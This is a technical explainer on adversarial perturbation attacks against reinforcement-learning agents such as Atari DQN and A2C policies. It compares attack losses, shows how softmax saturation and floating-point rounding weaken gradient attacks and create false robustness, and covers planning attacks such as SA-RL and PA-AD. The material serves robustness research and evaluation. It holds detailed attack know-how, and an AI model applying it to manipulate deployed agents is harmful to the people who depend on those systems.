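Once the policy saturates, the Q-values have much less effect on the expected-Q gradient. The expected-Q loss weights each action by its probability times the points the agent would lose by taking it, and the second action is now 148 times as probable as the third. The third action would have to lose the agent about 146 points to get as much weight as the second, but it loses only five. The expected-Q loss and preferred-action cross-entropy therefore have almost the same weights on this frame.

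Worst-action cross-entropy keeps its full gradient because its target has a weight of 1 − π(a_w|s+δ), which is largest when the target is improbable. The weight shrinks only as the target becomes probable, and by then the attack has succeeded. If the attacker maximised π(a_w|s+δ) instead of its logarithm, the same weights would be multiplied by that probability, which is 0.000045 at the start.

When a gradient attack on a confident policy fails, the remedy depends on the cause. The gradient may be too small, the runner-up action may dominate its direction, rounding may corrupt it, or the network's logits may not change when the input does.

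### Small gradients

The weights of preferred-action cross-entropy are about fifty times smaller at logits of (10, 5, 0) than at (2, 1, 0). If the network multiplies its logits by five, each ∇z_a also becomes five times larger, so the loss gradient shrinks by a factor of about ten.

Multiplying the whole gradient by a positive factor doesn't change the FGSM perturbation, which depends only on the signs of the gradient's entries. Huang and colleagues also used an ℓ2 version, which divides the gradient by its length, and an ℓ1 version, which changes the pixels with the largest gradient entries. The factor doesn't affect these perturbations either.

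The gradient's size matters when the attacker combines the gradient with a term that does not shrink with it. On a saturated policy, the Gaussian noise in Zhang and colleagues' MAD attack could determine the sign of almost every pixel change unless the attacker scaled the noise down in proportion to the gradient.

A penalty on the size of the perturbation causes a similar problem. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest change that would make a classifier give a chosen label. They minimised the size of the change plus a constant times a loss, and compared seven losses on 1,000 images. In one set of results on handwritten digits, cross-entropy always succeeded, but its changes were about 20% larger than those of a loss built on the logits (4.11 against 3.41). Three losses that used probabilities without a logarithm succeeded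 only 71% to 74% of the time. (The paper's text nevertheless calls cross-entropy the worst of the seven.)

Carlini and Wagner attribute the failures to the shape of the softmax. Along a straight line from the original image to the altered one, the target's logit rose almost linearly, so its probability stayed nearly flat at first and then climbed steeply. The constant multiplying the loss had to be huge to move the search out of the flat region, averaging a million for one of the probability losses, and after that the loss overwhelmed the penalty. PGD with sign steps and a fixed budget has no penalty to balance, so this result is not a reason to expect the expected-Q loss, which is also linear in the probabilities, to fail in the same way.

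### A direction set by the runner-up

Normalising the gradient does not change its direction. With logits of (10, 5, 0), the second action's logit receives over 99% of the positive gradient of the preferred-action cross-entropy. A sign step therefore moves each pixel in the direction that narrows the gap between the first and second logits, unless the gap between the first and third has a gradient of opposite sign at that pixel that is more than 148 times as large.

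This hurts the attack when the runner-up is hard to induce. Suppose the second action duplicates the preferred one, so its logit responds to the picture in nearly the same way. The largest allowed perturbation might narrow the five-unit gap to the duplicate by only 0.1, but could narrow the ten-unit gap to the third action by 11, enough to put that action on top. The gap to the third action is 110 times as responsive, but its weight in the combined gradient is 148 times smaller. An attack that follows this gradient therefore works mostly on the gap to the duplicate and may never change the action. Worst-action cross-entropy works on the gap to the third action from the start.

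The expected-Q loss also handles this case, because it does not push the attack toward a duplicate action with the same Q-value as the preferred action. However, the Q-values lose their influence when the runner-up is slightly worse than the preferred action, because the runner-up's small drop in value then outweighs the large drop from an action with a tiny probability.

Runner-up dominance occurs at much lower confidence than rounding errors do. A gap of five logits is enough to produce the weights in the table, and the preferred action's probability is then only 0.993.

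### Rounding

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Just above 1, neighbouring numbers are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so adding less than half that gap to 1 gives exactly 1. Near zero, the same format can store numbers as small as about 10⁻³⁸.

To prevent overflow, standard softmax code subtracts the largest logit from every logit before taking exponentials. The preferred action's exponential becomes 1, and the denominator becomes 1 + e^{−m}. When m is large enough, the computer rounds the denominator to 1, so the preferred action's probability becomes exactly 1 and its weight in preferred-action cross-entropy, π_{a*} − 1, becomes zero. The other weights stay nonzero because floating point can represent numbers very close to zero. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) named this failure Softmax Collapse in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, after finding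 that it stopped small networks from learning.

In *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Maaz (2026) derives that the collapse occurs when m exceeds b ln 2, where b is the number of significant binary digits.

| Number format | Significant digits (binary) | Margin at which π(a*) rounds to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 5.5 |
| 32-bit | 24 | 16.6 |
| 64-bit | 53 | 36.7 |

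Tests of standard code agree with these thresholds. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) reports a test of JAX's 32-bit functions on logits of (9, −9, −9), which have a margin of 17.3. The functions returned zero for the preferred action's log-probability, the loss and the preferred logit's gradient. In 64-bit arithmetic, Maaz's automated tests found that PyTorch's softmax failed at a gap of 37. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a slightly lower 32-bit threshold of about 16 because it uses the full spacing between numbers above 1 instead of half of it.

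The threshold applies to the margin, not the gap between the top two logits. If an agent has 18 actions and the 17 lower logits are tied, the margin is about 2.8 less than the gap, so the gap must reach about 19.5. But code that starts from 1 and adds the exponentials one at a time can round each of them away, and then a gap of 16.6 is enough.

Large logits can cause the failure at a smaller margin. Liu and colleagues describe PyTorch's loss as storing the largest logit plus the logarithm of the sum. If code adds the two in that order and the largest logit is 40, a logarithm below about 2 × 10⁻⁶ is lost to rounding. The logarithm gets that small at a margin of about 13. A DQN whose Q-values share a large state value would be vulnerable to this. Subtracting the largest Q-value from all of them before calling the loss function avoids the problem.

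### How rounding changes the direction

Multiplying the example's original logits by 20 gives (40, 20, 0). The exact weights of preferred-action cross-entropy are then about (−2 × 10⁻⁹, +2 × 10⁻⁹, +4 × 10⁻¹⁸). In 32-bit arithmetic, the first weight becomes 0 and the other two stay about the same, so the attack raises the second action's logit regardless of how the first action's logit changes.

In an example with two pixels, the first action's logit rises by 3 for each unit added to the left pixel and does not depend on the right one. The second action's logit rises by 1 for each unit added to either pixel. The correct sign step of one unit darkens the left pixel and brightens the right one, which lowers the first logit by 3, leaves the second unchanged and narrows the gap by 3. After rounding, the attack brightens both pixels. The first logit rises by 3 and the second by 2, so the gap widens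 by 1 and the agent favours the first action more strongly than before. Normalising the gradient cannot correct this, because the left pixel's sign is wrong.

The rounded weights also no longer sum to zero, so an attack on a dueling network wastes part of its budget changing the state value.

If all rival actions are more than about 88 logits behind, their exponentials also become too small for normal 32-bit floats. Once all the weights round to zero, FGSM returns the clean frame.

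The expected-Q loss has a similar problem. At logits of (40, 20, 0), the average Q-value is 5 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, which rounds to 5 in 32-bit arithmetic. The preferred action's weight depends on the difference between its own Q-value and this average, so it becomes zero. If the attacker first subtracts 5 from every Q-value, the values are 0, −1 and −5, and the average is −2 × 10⁻⁹, which a 32-bit number can represent accurately. Even standard softmax code then computes all the weights correctly. In exact arithmetic, the subtraction doesn't change the gradient, for the same reason that advantages and Q-values give the same gradient.

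MAD subtracts two nearly equal sets of probabilities, so it loses precision even when the policy is not confident. Barron and colleagues tested this subtraction on the original example's logits, (2, 1, 0), after lowering the first by 10⁻⁷ and raising the second by the same amount. In standard 32-bit code, the second action's gradient was nearly three times too small and the third action's had the wrong sign. MAD has no gradient at the clean frame, so an attack that starts there may just follow rounding errors.

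Worst-action cross-entropy escapes the problem until it succeeds. Its two large weights are close to −1 and +1, and rounding barely affects them.

### Networks that do not respond to the input

The gradient of each of these losses is a weighted sum of the logit gradients ∇z_a. If no small change to the frame affects any logit, the loss gradient is zero whatever the weights. This can happen when the agent rounds its input to a few brightness levels before passing it to the network, because a rounding function is flat between its steps. It can also happen when the relevant units are switched off for every nearby frame.

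A different loss will not help, but the attacker might do better by searching from random points, taking larger steps or using a method that needs no gradients. Croce and Hein include one such method, Square Attack, in their AutoAttack test suite to catch failures of this kind. It uses up to 5,000 queries to the network per image, which would be very slow to repeat for every frame of a game.

Yu and colleagues report that one classifier correctly labelled 47% to 49% of altered images under 100-step attacks with five different losses, but only 39.8% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack combines several losses and search methods, so the comparison does not show which part made the difference, but it suggests that the loss was not the main obstacle.

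### Losses that saturate less

The simplest way to avoid a small or badly rounded gradient is to maximise −m. This keeps the exact direction of the preferred-action cross-entropy gradient, including its bias towards the runner-up, but removes the factor 1 − π_{a*}.

Other remedies change the gradient's direction. The next table gives their weights at logits of (10, 5, 0), scaled so that the largest weight is 1. Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss to be unaffected by the scale of the logits.

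| Loss | First action | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred-action cross-entropy | −1 | +0.99 | +0.01 |
| Same, logits divided by 5 | −1 | +0.73 | +0.27 |
| Same, logits divided by 100 | −1 | +0.51 | +0.49 |
| Margin loss, runner-up | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| DLR loss | −0.5 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Margin loss, third action as target | −1 | 0 | +1 |

A margin loss is a difference between two logits. The untargeted version, max_{b≠a*} z_b − z_{a*}, becomes positive exactly when another action overtakes the preferred one. Carlini and Wagner's best loss was a targeted version, which raises a chosen logit relative to the highest of the others until the target leads. Neither version contains a softmax that can saturate. Their drawback is that each gradient involves only two actions at a time. On a confident policy, the gradient of the untargeted margin loss has almost the same direction as that of ordinary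 cross-entropy, so an attacker using sign steps gains little from it until rounding affects the cross-entropy gradient.

A loss that adds up all the raw logits has a different problem, because it treats changes of the same size as equally important even when their effects on the output differ. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* gives the example of a logit rising from −100 to −90, which has practically no effect on the output, while a drop in the highest logit from 10 to 0 has a very large effect. An attack on an agent could therefore use its perturbation budget on actions that have no chance of becoming the top one.

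The DLR loss is

−(z_{a*} − max_{b≠a*} z_b) / (z_{(1)} − z_{(3)}),

where z_{(1)} and z_{(3)} are the highest and third-highest logits. It equals −0.5 for logits of (2, 1, 0) and also for (10, 5, 0). Under sign steps, neither the scale of a DQN's rewards nor the agent's overall confidence affects the attack.

Its denominator causes problems in games because it makes the loss push down the third-highest logit, which in the example belongs to the disastrous action. The loss also needs at least three actions, and the targeted version needs four, so neither version works on cart-pole, which has two. If the second- and third-highest logits belong to duplicate buttons and always stay equal, the numerator equals the denominator, and the loss is constant at −1 on every frame where the preferred action has the highest logit.

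Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 image classifiers under a per-pixel limit. When they attacked with their own version of PGD, the classifiers correctly labelled an average of 54.0% of altered images under cross-entropy, 49.5% under the margin loss and 48.5% under DLR. The two logit-based losses were close on average, but on individual models the margin loss was up to 21 percentage points weaker than DLR and never more than 5 points stronger. Under an ℓ2 limit, the choice of loss made little difference.

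### Temperature and precision

Dividing the logits by a temperature inside the loss does not change how the agent itself acts. At a temperature of 5, the confident example has the same weights as the original one. The temperature is hard to choose because a very high value directs much of the gradient toward actions that the attacker cannot induce.

Yu and colleagues choose the scale of the logits automatically. An earlier loss, MIFPE (Minimize the Impact of Floating-point Errors), divides all the logits by the gap between the top two and then applies cross-entropy. Logits of (2, 1, 0) and (10, 5, 0) both become (2, 1, 0), with a gap of 1, and so give the same weights. Their newer version, T-MIFPE, recalculates the scale at every step to maximize the coefficient on the gradient of the gap between the top two logits. In the example, this sets the gap to about 1.14. The attacker must treat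 the scale as a constant when differentiating and must handle ties between the top two logits, where the original gap is zero.

Yu and colleagues found that T-MIFPE was stronger than plain cross-entropy on all the classifiers they tested, often by two or three percentage points, and they attribute this to smaller floating-point errors. But rescaling also gives more weight to actions (or labels) other than the runner-up. Their comparison of losses does not include plain cross-entropy in 64-bit arithmetic, which would separate the two explanations.

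Higher precision takes little extra computation when a network has at most 18 outputs. Liu and colleagues found that converting only the logits and the loss calculation to 64-bit removed the errors they were studying, even though the rest of the network stayed in 32-bit. An attacker can do the same, because the corrected weights are close to zero and a 32-bit network can backpropagate them. Prieto and colleagues found that 64-bit arithmetic only postponed the collapse in networks whose logits kept growing during training. A fixed agent's logits do not keep growing, so 64-bit is enough if its margins stay below 36.7, although it does not reduce the runner-up's dominance.

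Barron and colleagues instead rewrite the softmax so that it never adds 1 to e^{−m} directly, which keeps 32-bit gradients accurate up to a margin of about 88. Maaz found that an early version of their code returned invalid gradients when every logit but one was effectively minus infinity, a bug they have since fixed. The bug would matter in a game where the program blocks illegal moves by setting their logits to minus infinity and only one legal move remains.

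Trying each alternative action as a target addresses both saturation and runner-up dominance. The attacker runs worst-action cross-entropy or a targeted margin loss once per alternative and keeps the perturbation whose resulting action has the lowest clean-state Q-value. With 18 actions and ten steps per attack, this takes 170 forward and backward passes per frame instead of ten, although the attacker can process the targets in parallel. AutoAttack reduces the number of runs on image classifiers by trying only nine target labels.

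### False robustness from a weak loss

If an attack fails because of its loss, the agent keeps its score and looks robust. This happened in image classification with defensive distillation, which trains a network with a high softmax temperature, such as 100, and then uses it at a temperature of 1. To fit its training data at the high temperature, the network learns much larger logits. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. The cross-entropy gradients usually rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so existing attacks found no adversarial examples.

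Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that distilled networks were still vulnerable. They reduced the inputs to the softmax and made two minor changes to a standard attack, which then produced the label they wanted on 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

Croce and Hein isolated the effect of logit scale on another classifier. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was zero, and a 100-step PGD attack did little. Dividing the logits by a constant, with no other change to the attack, sharply lowered the measured robustness. Yu and colleagues found that one defence appeared to classify 79.1% of altered images correctly when the attack used cross-entropy, but only 40.1% when it used the margin loss.

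The same illusion is possible with a game-playing agent. Multiplying every logit by 20 doesn't change how an agent plays if it always takes its top action, but a 32-bit attack with preferred-action cross-entropy may stop working. If the agent samples its actions, the multiplication also makes its play less random. A defence that trains a DQN to keep a large gap between its Q-values could both make the agent's decisions harder to change and make the attack's gradient less useful, and a score under a single loss cannot separate these two effects.

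In 32-bit arithmetic, an action's probability rounds to exactly 1 only when all the other actions together have a probability below about 1 in 17 million. Barron and colleagues note that margins this large are uncommon in ordinary large-scale training. An agent that samples its actions and was trained with an entropy bonus is unlikely to reach this level of confidence often. A DQN reaches it when its best Q-value leads by 17 at a temperature of 1, which happens easily if the rewards are large. The measurements above show that the failure is real, but they come from image classifiers and small networks trained on arithmetic. Huang and colleagues report scores for Atari agents without logit margins, so these results don't establish how common the failure is among such agents.

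An evaluator with access to the network can look for it directly:

- Record the margin at each frame, along with the share of gradient entries that are exactly zero. Many zeros on frames with large margins point to saturation.
- Add up the computed logit weights. For any loss that depends on the frame only through the softmax, the sum should be zero apart from tiny rounding errors. Maaz's test of softmax code uses the same property.
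- Repeat the attack with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000, and with the loss in 64-bit arithmetic. If the agent's score drops, the original attack was too weak.
- Play whole games under several losses, including a targeted one, and report the lowest average score. In Yu and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, the margin loss was slightly weaker than cross-entropy on all five models, so replacing one loss with another is not always an improvement.
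- Compare the result with random noise and with a gradient-free attack of the same budget. A gradient attack that does less damage than either has probably failed.

These checks could help explain why Oikarinen and colleagues' standard A3C agent scored so much higher on Pong under PGD than under GWC. If rescaling the logits or changing the target lowered the PGD score, that would show the agent was vulnerable all along. If the score stayed high under every check, loose bounds would become the more likely explanation.

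## Why a per-step loss can miss the lowest return

An attacker who avoids saturation and finds the best possible value of the loss on every frame may still not minimise the agent's return. All the losses described so far measure a perturbation's effect on the current action, and the attacker optimises each frame separately. Sun and colleagues call such attacks myopic. An attacker who plans ahead may let the agent play well for a while so that it reaches a state where a mistake lowers the return more.

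### A game with two decisions

Suppose a game starts in state s1, where the agent can stop or continue. Stopping ends the game with a reward of 5. Continuing pays nothing and leads to state s2, where the agent either collects a reward of 10 or misses it and gets 0. The game then ends, and there is no discounting. The agent continues with probability 0.9 at s1 and collects with probability 0.9 at s2. In each state, the attacker can shift up to 0.6 of the probability from one action to the other. (This attacker sets the probabilities directly, which leaves out the difficulty of finding a suitable perturbation.)

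Without an attack, the expected return from s2 is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the expected return from s1 is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.6. If the attacker lowers the probability of the preferred action to 0.3 in both states, the expected return is 0.3 × 10 = 3 from s2 and 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.4 from s1. If the attacker instead makes the agent certain to continue at s1 and then attacks it at s2, the expected return from s1 falls to 3.

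| Attack | Probability of continuing at s1 | Probability of collecting at s2 | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| Lower the preferred action in both states | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.4 |
| Leave s1 alone, lower the preferred action at s2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| Raise the preferred action at s1, lower it at s2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 3.0 |

No allowed attack can reduce the agent's return below 3.0. Once the attack has reduced the return from s2 to 3, any game that stops at s1 gives the agent 5 instead of 3.

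Each half of the myopic attack lowers the return when used alone. Perturbing only s1, to make the agent less likely to continue, cuts the return from 8.6 to 6.2. Perturbing only s2 cuts it to 3.2. Doing both gives 4.4, which is worse for the attacker than perturbing s2 alone, because in most games the agent then takes a safe return of 5 at s1 and never reaches s2, where it would have done badly. Kos and Song's rule of attacking only when the state value is high happens to help here, since with a threshold between 8.6 and 9 the attacker would perturb only s2.

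All four kinds of loss lead to the same mistake at s1. Continuing is the preferred action, so preferred-action cross-entropy lowers its probability. The clean Q-values are 9 for continuing and 5 for stopping, so worst-action cross-entropy targets stopping, and the expected-Q loss also favours it. A distribution-difference loss based on total variation favours the largest available change, which is the 0.6 drop in the probability of continuing.

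The KL divergence can be an even worse choice of loss. If the attacker could raise the preferred action's probability to within about 0.000014 of 1, the divergence would be larger than for the drop of 0.6. The attacker would then raise that probability in both states, and the agent would score almost 10.

### When patience pays

The myopic attack fails because continuing is the better choice for an undisturbed agent and the worse choice for an agent under attack. Suppose the agent collects with probability β and the attacker can lower this by x. Sun and colleagues' proof uses a game of this shape, with conditions that amount to

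βr₁ + (1 − β)r₂ > r₃ > (β − x)r₁ + (1 − β + x)r₂,

where r₁ is the reward for collecting, r₂ the reward for missing and r₃ the reward for stopping. (The paper prints r₂ where the last expression needs r₁.) In the example, this reads 9 > 5 > 3. If stopping paid only 2, pushing the agent to stop would be right, and lowering the preferred action in both states would give the lowest possible return, 2.3.

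The right-hand side depends on the attacker's budget, so the best attack on the same agent in the same game can change with it.

| Largest shift in probability | Lower the preferred action in both states | Steer the agent into s2 and attack there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 4.6 | 1.0 |

With a shift of less than 0.4, the attacker cannot reduce the return from s2 below the 5 from stopping, so the myopic attack is optimal. Above 0.4, steering is better, and once the shift exceeds about 0.65, the myopic attack becomes weaker because it ends nearly every game at s1. If the return stops falling as an evaluator raises the budget, the cause may therefore be the loss rather than the agent's robustness.

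The gap is widest for an agent that always takes its top action, as a DQN does. If the attacker can change that action in either state, the myopic attack ends the game at s1 and the agent gets a reward of 5, while leaving s1 alone and attacking at s2 gives the agent no reward.

### The four lemmas

Sun and colleagues say that an attack has an "optimal formulation" if, for every game, policy and budget, all the perturbations that solve its objective also give the lowest possible return. A single counterexample is enough to show that an attack doesn't meet this definition, and Lemmas 25 to 28 give at least one for each of the four families of loss.

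| Lemma | Family | What the lemma states |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Minimise the preferred action's probability (MinBest) | In some game, no solution is optimal |
| 26 | Maximise the worst action's probability (MaxWorst) | In some game, at least one solution is not optimal |
| 27 | Minimise the expected Q-value (MinQ) | In some game, at least one solution is not optimal |
| 28 | Maximise the change in the distribution (MaxDiff) | In some game, at least one solution is not optimal |

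The statement about MinBest is stronger than the other three because it rules out an attacker happening to pick an optimal solution from several equally good ones.

This difference does not mean that MaxWorst and MinQ are closer to optimal. The main proof of Lemma 26 uses a game in which both first moves lead to a further decision. Suppose one branch pays 10 or 0, the other pays 6 or 4, and the agent takes the better action with probability 0.9 everywhere. The branches are worth 9 and 5.8 to an undisturbed agent, but shifting 0.6 of the probability to the worse action reduces them to 3 and 4.6. MaxWorst pushes the agent towards the branch worth 5.8, although the attack can produce a lower return in the other branch. The only solution to its objective in this game is not optimal, so the game also supports the stronger statement. The same game works for MinQ against an agent that samples its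 actions. The stopping game is another such case for all four families, provided that the attacker measures the change in the distribution by total variation.

Lemma 26 also covers a second definition of the worst action. Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker who knew the worst possible policy could use that policy's Q-values instead of the agent's own. In the stopping game, the worst policy always misses at s2, so continuing has a Q-value of 0 and becomes the target at s1. With a shift of 0.6, this target gives a return of 3.0, which is optimal for the attacker, but with a shift of 0.2 it gives 7.0, when lowering the preferred action in both states would have given 6.4. The worst policy's Q-values are based on an attacker with complete control, so they overstate what a weak attacker can achieve later.

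The paper's own counterexample to this second definition has a single decision with three actions, so it doesn't involve planning. MaxWorst does not distinguish between taking probability from the best action and taking it from the second-best. In the earlier three-action example, moving 0.1 of probability to the third action lowers the agent's expected return by 0.5 if it comes from the first action and by 0.4 if it comes from the second.

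### What the lemmas leave open

The proofs show that each loss can fail, but we can't infer from them how often this happens in Atari or how much it changes the score. Sun and colleagues choose the rewards to make each loss fail, and they let the attacker change the probabilities in each state independently within a fixed range. An attacker with a small pixel budget may not be able to make the same changes. The lemmas also can't be used to rank the four losses, since all of them fail the test.

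A per-step loss goes wrong in this way only if the continuing attack changes which actions are worst. If later attacks lower the value of every action by about the same amount, the actions keep their ranking, and a loss that uses clean Q-values still steers the agent toward the worst ones. This is probably common in Pong, where each point starts a new rally from much the same position. Preferred-action cross-entropy took a Pong DQN to the lowest possible score, so planning ahead could not lower it further. An attacker that plans ahead has more to gain in games where the agent can walk into a trap or finish early with a modest score.

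The lemmas also concern the exact solutions of each objective. A real attacker has to search for a perturbation, and may lower the return more with a myopic loss that is easy to optimise than with a perfect objective that is hard to optimise. Sun and colleagues saw this on Atari, where an attack with an optimal formulation barely lowered most scores.

### Learning the perturbation from the score

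That attack comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, and Sun and colleagues call it SA-RL. It treats the attacker as a second reinforcement-learning agent. The victim's policy is fixed, so from the attacker's side the victim is simply part of the environment. The attacker sees the clean state s, its action is the altered observation ŝ, and its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. The next state s' follows with probability

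p̂(s'|s,ŝ) = Σ_a π(a|ŝ) p(s'|s,a).

The attacker's problem is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a sequence of decisions, as long as the victim's choice depends only on its current observation. Under mild conditions, such a process has an optimal policy, which here is the attack that gives the victim the lowest return. In the theory, the attacker receives a large penalty for any observation too far from s, which keeps it within its budget.

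In practice, the attacker is a neural network that outputs a perturbation. The program clips the perturbation to the budget, shows the altered observation to the victim, and records the negative of the victim's reward as the attacker's reward. A standard algorithm such as PPO then trains the network on these rewards. In the stopping game, the victim's average reward is 3 when it continues and 5 when it stops, so an attacker trained this way would learn to let it continue. This training needs no gradients from the victim and no per-step loss. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they describe the trained attacker, because a network trained on finite experience may not find the best attack.

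The paper illustrates the theory on a small grid with a target worth +1 and traps worth −1. The agent's policy is exactly optimal and involves no neural network. The attacker can make the agent see any of the four neighbouring cells instead of its own. Under the optimal attack, the agent repeatedly walks into a trap and never reaches the target. The paper gives the agent's reward as minus infinity, which must be the undiscounted total, because the return cannot fall below −10 at the stated discount factor of 0.9. The attack exploits a route that is safe only for an agent that can see where it is.

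Zhang and colleagues distinguish this weakness of the policy from errors in the network that processes the observation, and they expect network errors to be the main weakness of Atari agents. If so, an attacker on Atari gains more from being able to change the action at all than from choosing the right moment to change it. This would help explain why myopic losses do so much damage on Atari.

Russo and Proutiere (2019) had already objected in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* that existing attacks were heuristics borrowed from image classification. They proposed defining the attacker's objective first and then finding the attack that optimises it. Russo and Proutiere (2021) presented the work at the American Control Conference and stressed that this idea applies to decision processes in general and does not depend on deep learning.

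Both methods are hard to train on images because an Atari perturbation has 28,224 entries and the attacker learns only from the score, which does not show which pixels helped. Zhang and colleagues tested SA-RL on simulated robots with 11 to 111 inputs, where it lowered the reward of standard agents more than any of the five other attacks they tried. According to Sun and colleagues, Russo and Proutiere handle images by extracting a small set of features and training the attacker on those. This makes learning easier, but someone has to know which features matter in each game.

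Russo and Proutiere find that attacks do less harm to smooth policies, which change little when the observation changes. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' bound on lost value. In the stopping game, a smooth policy corresponds to a small shift, and the myopic attack is already optimal when the shift is below 0.4. Planning may therefore help the attacker less against very smooth policies.

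### A director and an actor

Sun and colleagues' own method, Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD), plans ahead without learning to draw perturbations. It splits the work between a "director", which reinforcement learning trains, and an "actor", which uses the victim's gradients. (This actor is part of the attack and has no connection with the actor in actor-critic methods.) At each step:

1. The director looks at the clean state and chooses how the victim's behaviour should change.
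2. The actor searches within the budget for a perturbation that produces this change.
3. The victim acts on the altered frame, and the environment returns a reward and the next state.
4. The director receives the victim's reward with the sign reversed and uses it to improve its later choices.

If the victim always takes its top action, the director only has to name an action. In Atari, it chooses among a few actions, while SA-RL has to choose a value for every input. In the stopping game, the director would learn to name "continue" at s1 and "miss" at s2. It leaves the victim's choice unchanged by naming the action the victim was going to take anyway.

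If the director chooses an action that the actor cannot induce, the victim takes a different action and the director learns from the resulting score. The director therefore learns by trial and error which actions are worth targeting, a problem that worst-action cross-entropy does not solve.

When the victim samples its actions, the director must give the actor a more detailed instruction. It outputs one number per action. These numbers lie between −1 and 1, sum to zero, and give a direction in which to change the probabilities. The actor then pushes the policy as far as possible in that direction. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one optimal attack within the budget goes as far as it can in its chosen direction. For example, in the stopping game with the return from s2 reduced to 3, the expected return is 5 − 2p, where p is the probability of continuing, so the best p for the attacker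 lies at one end of the allowed range. The myopic losses also push p to an end of the range at s1, but to the wrong one.

The method also provably does the most damage possible within the budget if the director learns its best policy and the actor solves its problem exactly. Neither condition is guaranteed in practice. The director is a neural network trained for 5 million frames against DQN victims and 10 million against A2C victims, and the actor takes a single FGSM step. The director also has to be retrained for each victim, which an ordinary gradient attack doesn't require.

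PA-AD nevertheless begins training with an advantage over SA-RL. Its untrained actor already pushes the victim's policy a long way in some direction, so the attack behaves roughly like MaxDiff, while an untrained SA-RL attacker adds something close to random noise. SA-RL also depends more on its settings. Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of settings on a simulated walking robot that normally earns a reward of about 4,500. With SA-RL, only one combination brought the reward to between 1,000 and 2,000, whereas about a fifth of the PA-AD runs brought it below 2,000.

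### The loss inside the actor

The director cannot change a pixel. For a victim that always takes its top action, the actor receives the named action â and maximises

J_D = π(â|s+δ) − max_{a≠â} π(a|s+δ).

This is a per-step loss like the earlier ones, but the director chooses the target. It is positive exactly when â is the top action. Sun and colleagues note that the attacker can implement it as a hinge loss, a kind of margin loss, or use cross-entropy to raise the probability of â. The cross-entropy version is worst-action cross-entropy with â in place of a_w.

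These versions have the same aim but different gradients. The table gives their logit weights when the director picks the third action in the three-action example, at the original logits and at the larger logits of a confident policy.

| Actor's loss | Weights at logits (2, 1, 0) | Weights at logits (10, 5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of probabilities, J_D | −0.283, +0.141, +0.142 | −0.0067, +0.0066, +0.0001 |
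| Cross-entropy towards â | −0.665, −0.245, +0.910 | −0.993, −0.007, +1.000 |
| Difference of logits | −1, 0, +1 | −1, 0, +1 |

If the attacker differentiates J_D as written, only half of the upward push goes to the third action at the original logits, and only about 1% at the larger ones. The rest goes to the second action, which the director did not choose. An exact solution of J_D would still induce the third action whenever the budget allows it, but a single FGSM step follows the gradient at the clean frame and may fail to induce it. The director would then learn that choosing the third action does not produce it, and would plan around a limit caused by the actor's loss rather than by the victim. Saturation and a bias towards the runner-up can therefore weaken PA-AD as they weaken simpler attacks.

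Victims that sample their actions need another loss, because the actor has to follow a direction. Sun and colleagues maximise

J = ‖π(·|s+δ) − π(·|s)‖ + λ cos(π(·|s+δ) − π(·|s), d),

where d is the director's direction. The norm rewards a large change in the probabilities, and the cosine rewards a change that points the right way. Setting λ anywhere from 0.2 to 5 made little difference on two Atari games and two simulated robots. At the clean frame, the probabilities have not changed, so the cosine involves a division by zero and the norm has no derivative. An implementation has to start slightly away from the clean frame, as with MAD. (The printed algorithm then moves the pixels by the sign of δ, where it presumably means the sign of the gradient.)

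### Q-values that include the attack

An attacker can also plan ahead by keeping the expected-Q loss and replacing its Q-values. At s1, the clean Q-values are 9 for continuing and 5 for stopping, which give logit weights of (−0.36, +0.36) and push the agent to stop. If the Q-values include the attack at s2, they become 3 and 5. The weights are then (+0.18, −0.18), and the same loss pushes the agent to continue. The original loss is short-sighted because it uses clean Q-values, not because it is computed one frame at a time.

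Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, prove a general version of this relationship for a fixed victim. The long-run value to the attacker of showing the victim an observation is minus the average Q-value of the actions the victim then takes, provided that the Q-values already account for the best attack on later steps. The attacker therefore does not need a separate value function. Their version also penalises the attacker for straying from a default distribution of perturbations, such as a uniform one over the allowed budget. They use the result to train robust agents, because training an agent and a separate attacker in turn takes twice as many interactions with the environment.

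Liang and colleagues' Q_adv is another estimate of these values. On a standard Atari network with loose bounds, Q_adv would overestimate the attacker's control, as the worst-policy Q-values do in the stopping game. An attack that uses it could then steer the agent towards a state where a low return depends on actions the real attacker could not force.

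## How the losses compare in Atari experiments

Sun and colleagues tested three of the four loss families on Atari agents, seven trained with DQN and six with A2C. Each score in the table is an average over 1,000 episodes. All attacks on a given agent had the same budget, which limited how much each pixel could change on a scale from 0 to 1.

The comparison doesn't include the expected-Q loss, because the attack labelled MinQ uses Pattanaik and colleagues' method of targeting the worst action. A2C agents have no Q-network, so they have no MinQ score. Korkmaz's 2020 momentum variant uses the same loss as MinBest but a better search, which moves along a running combination of past gradients and computes each new gradient slightly ahead of its current position. In PA-AD, a trained director chooses what the agent should do.

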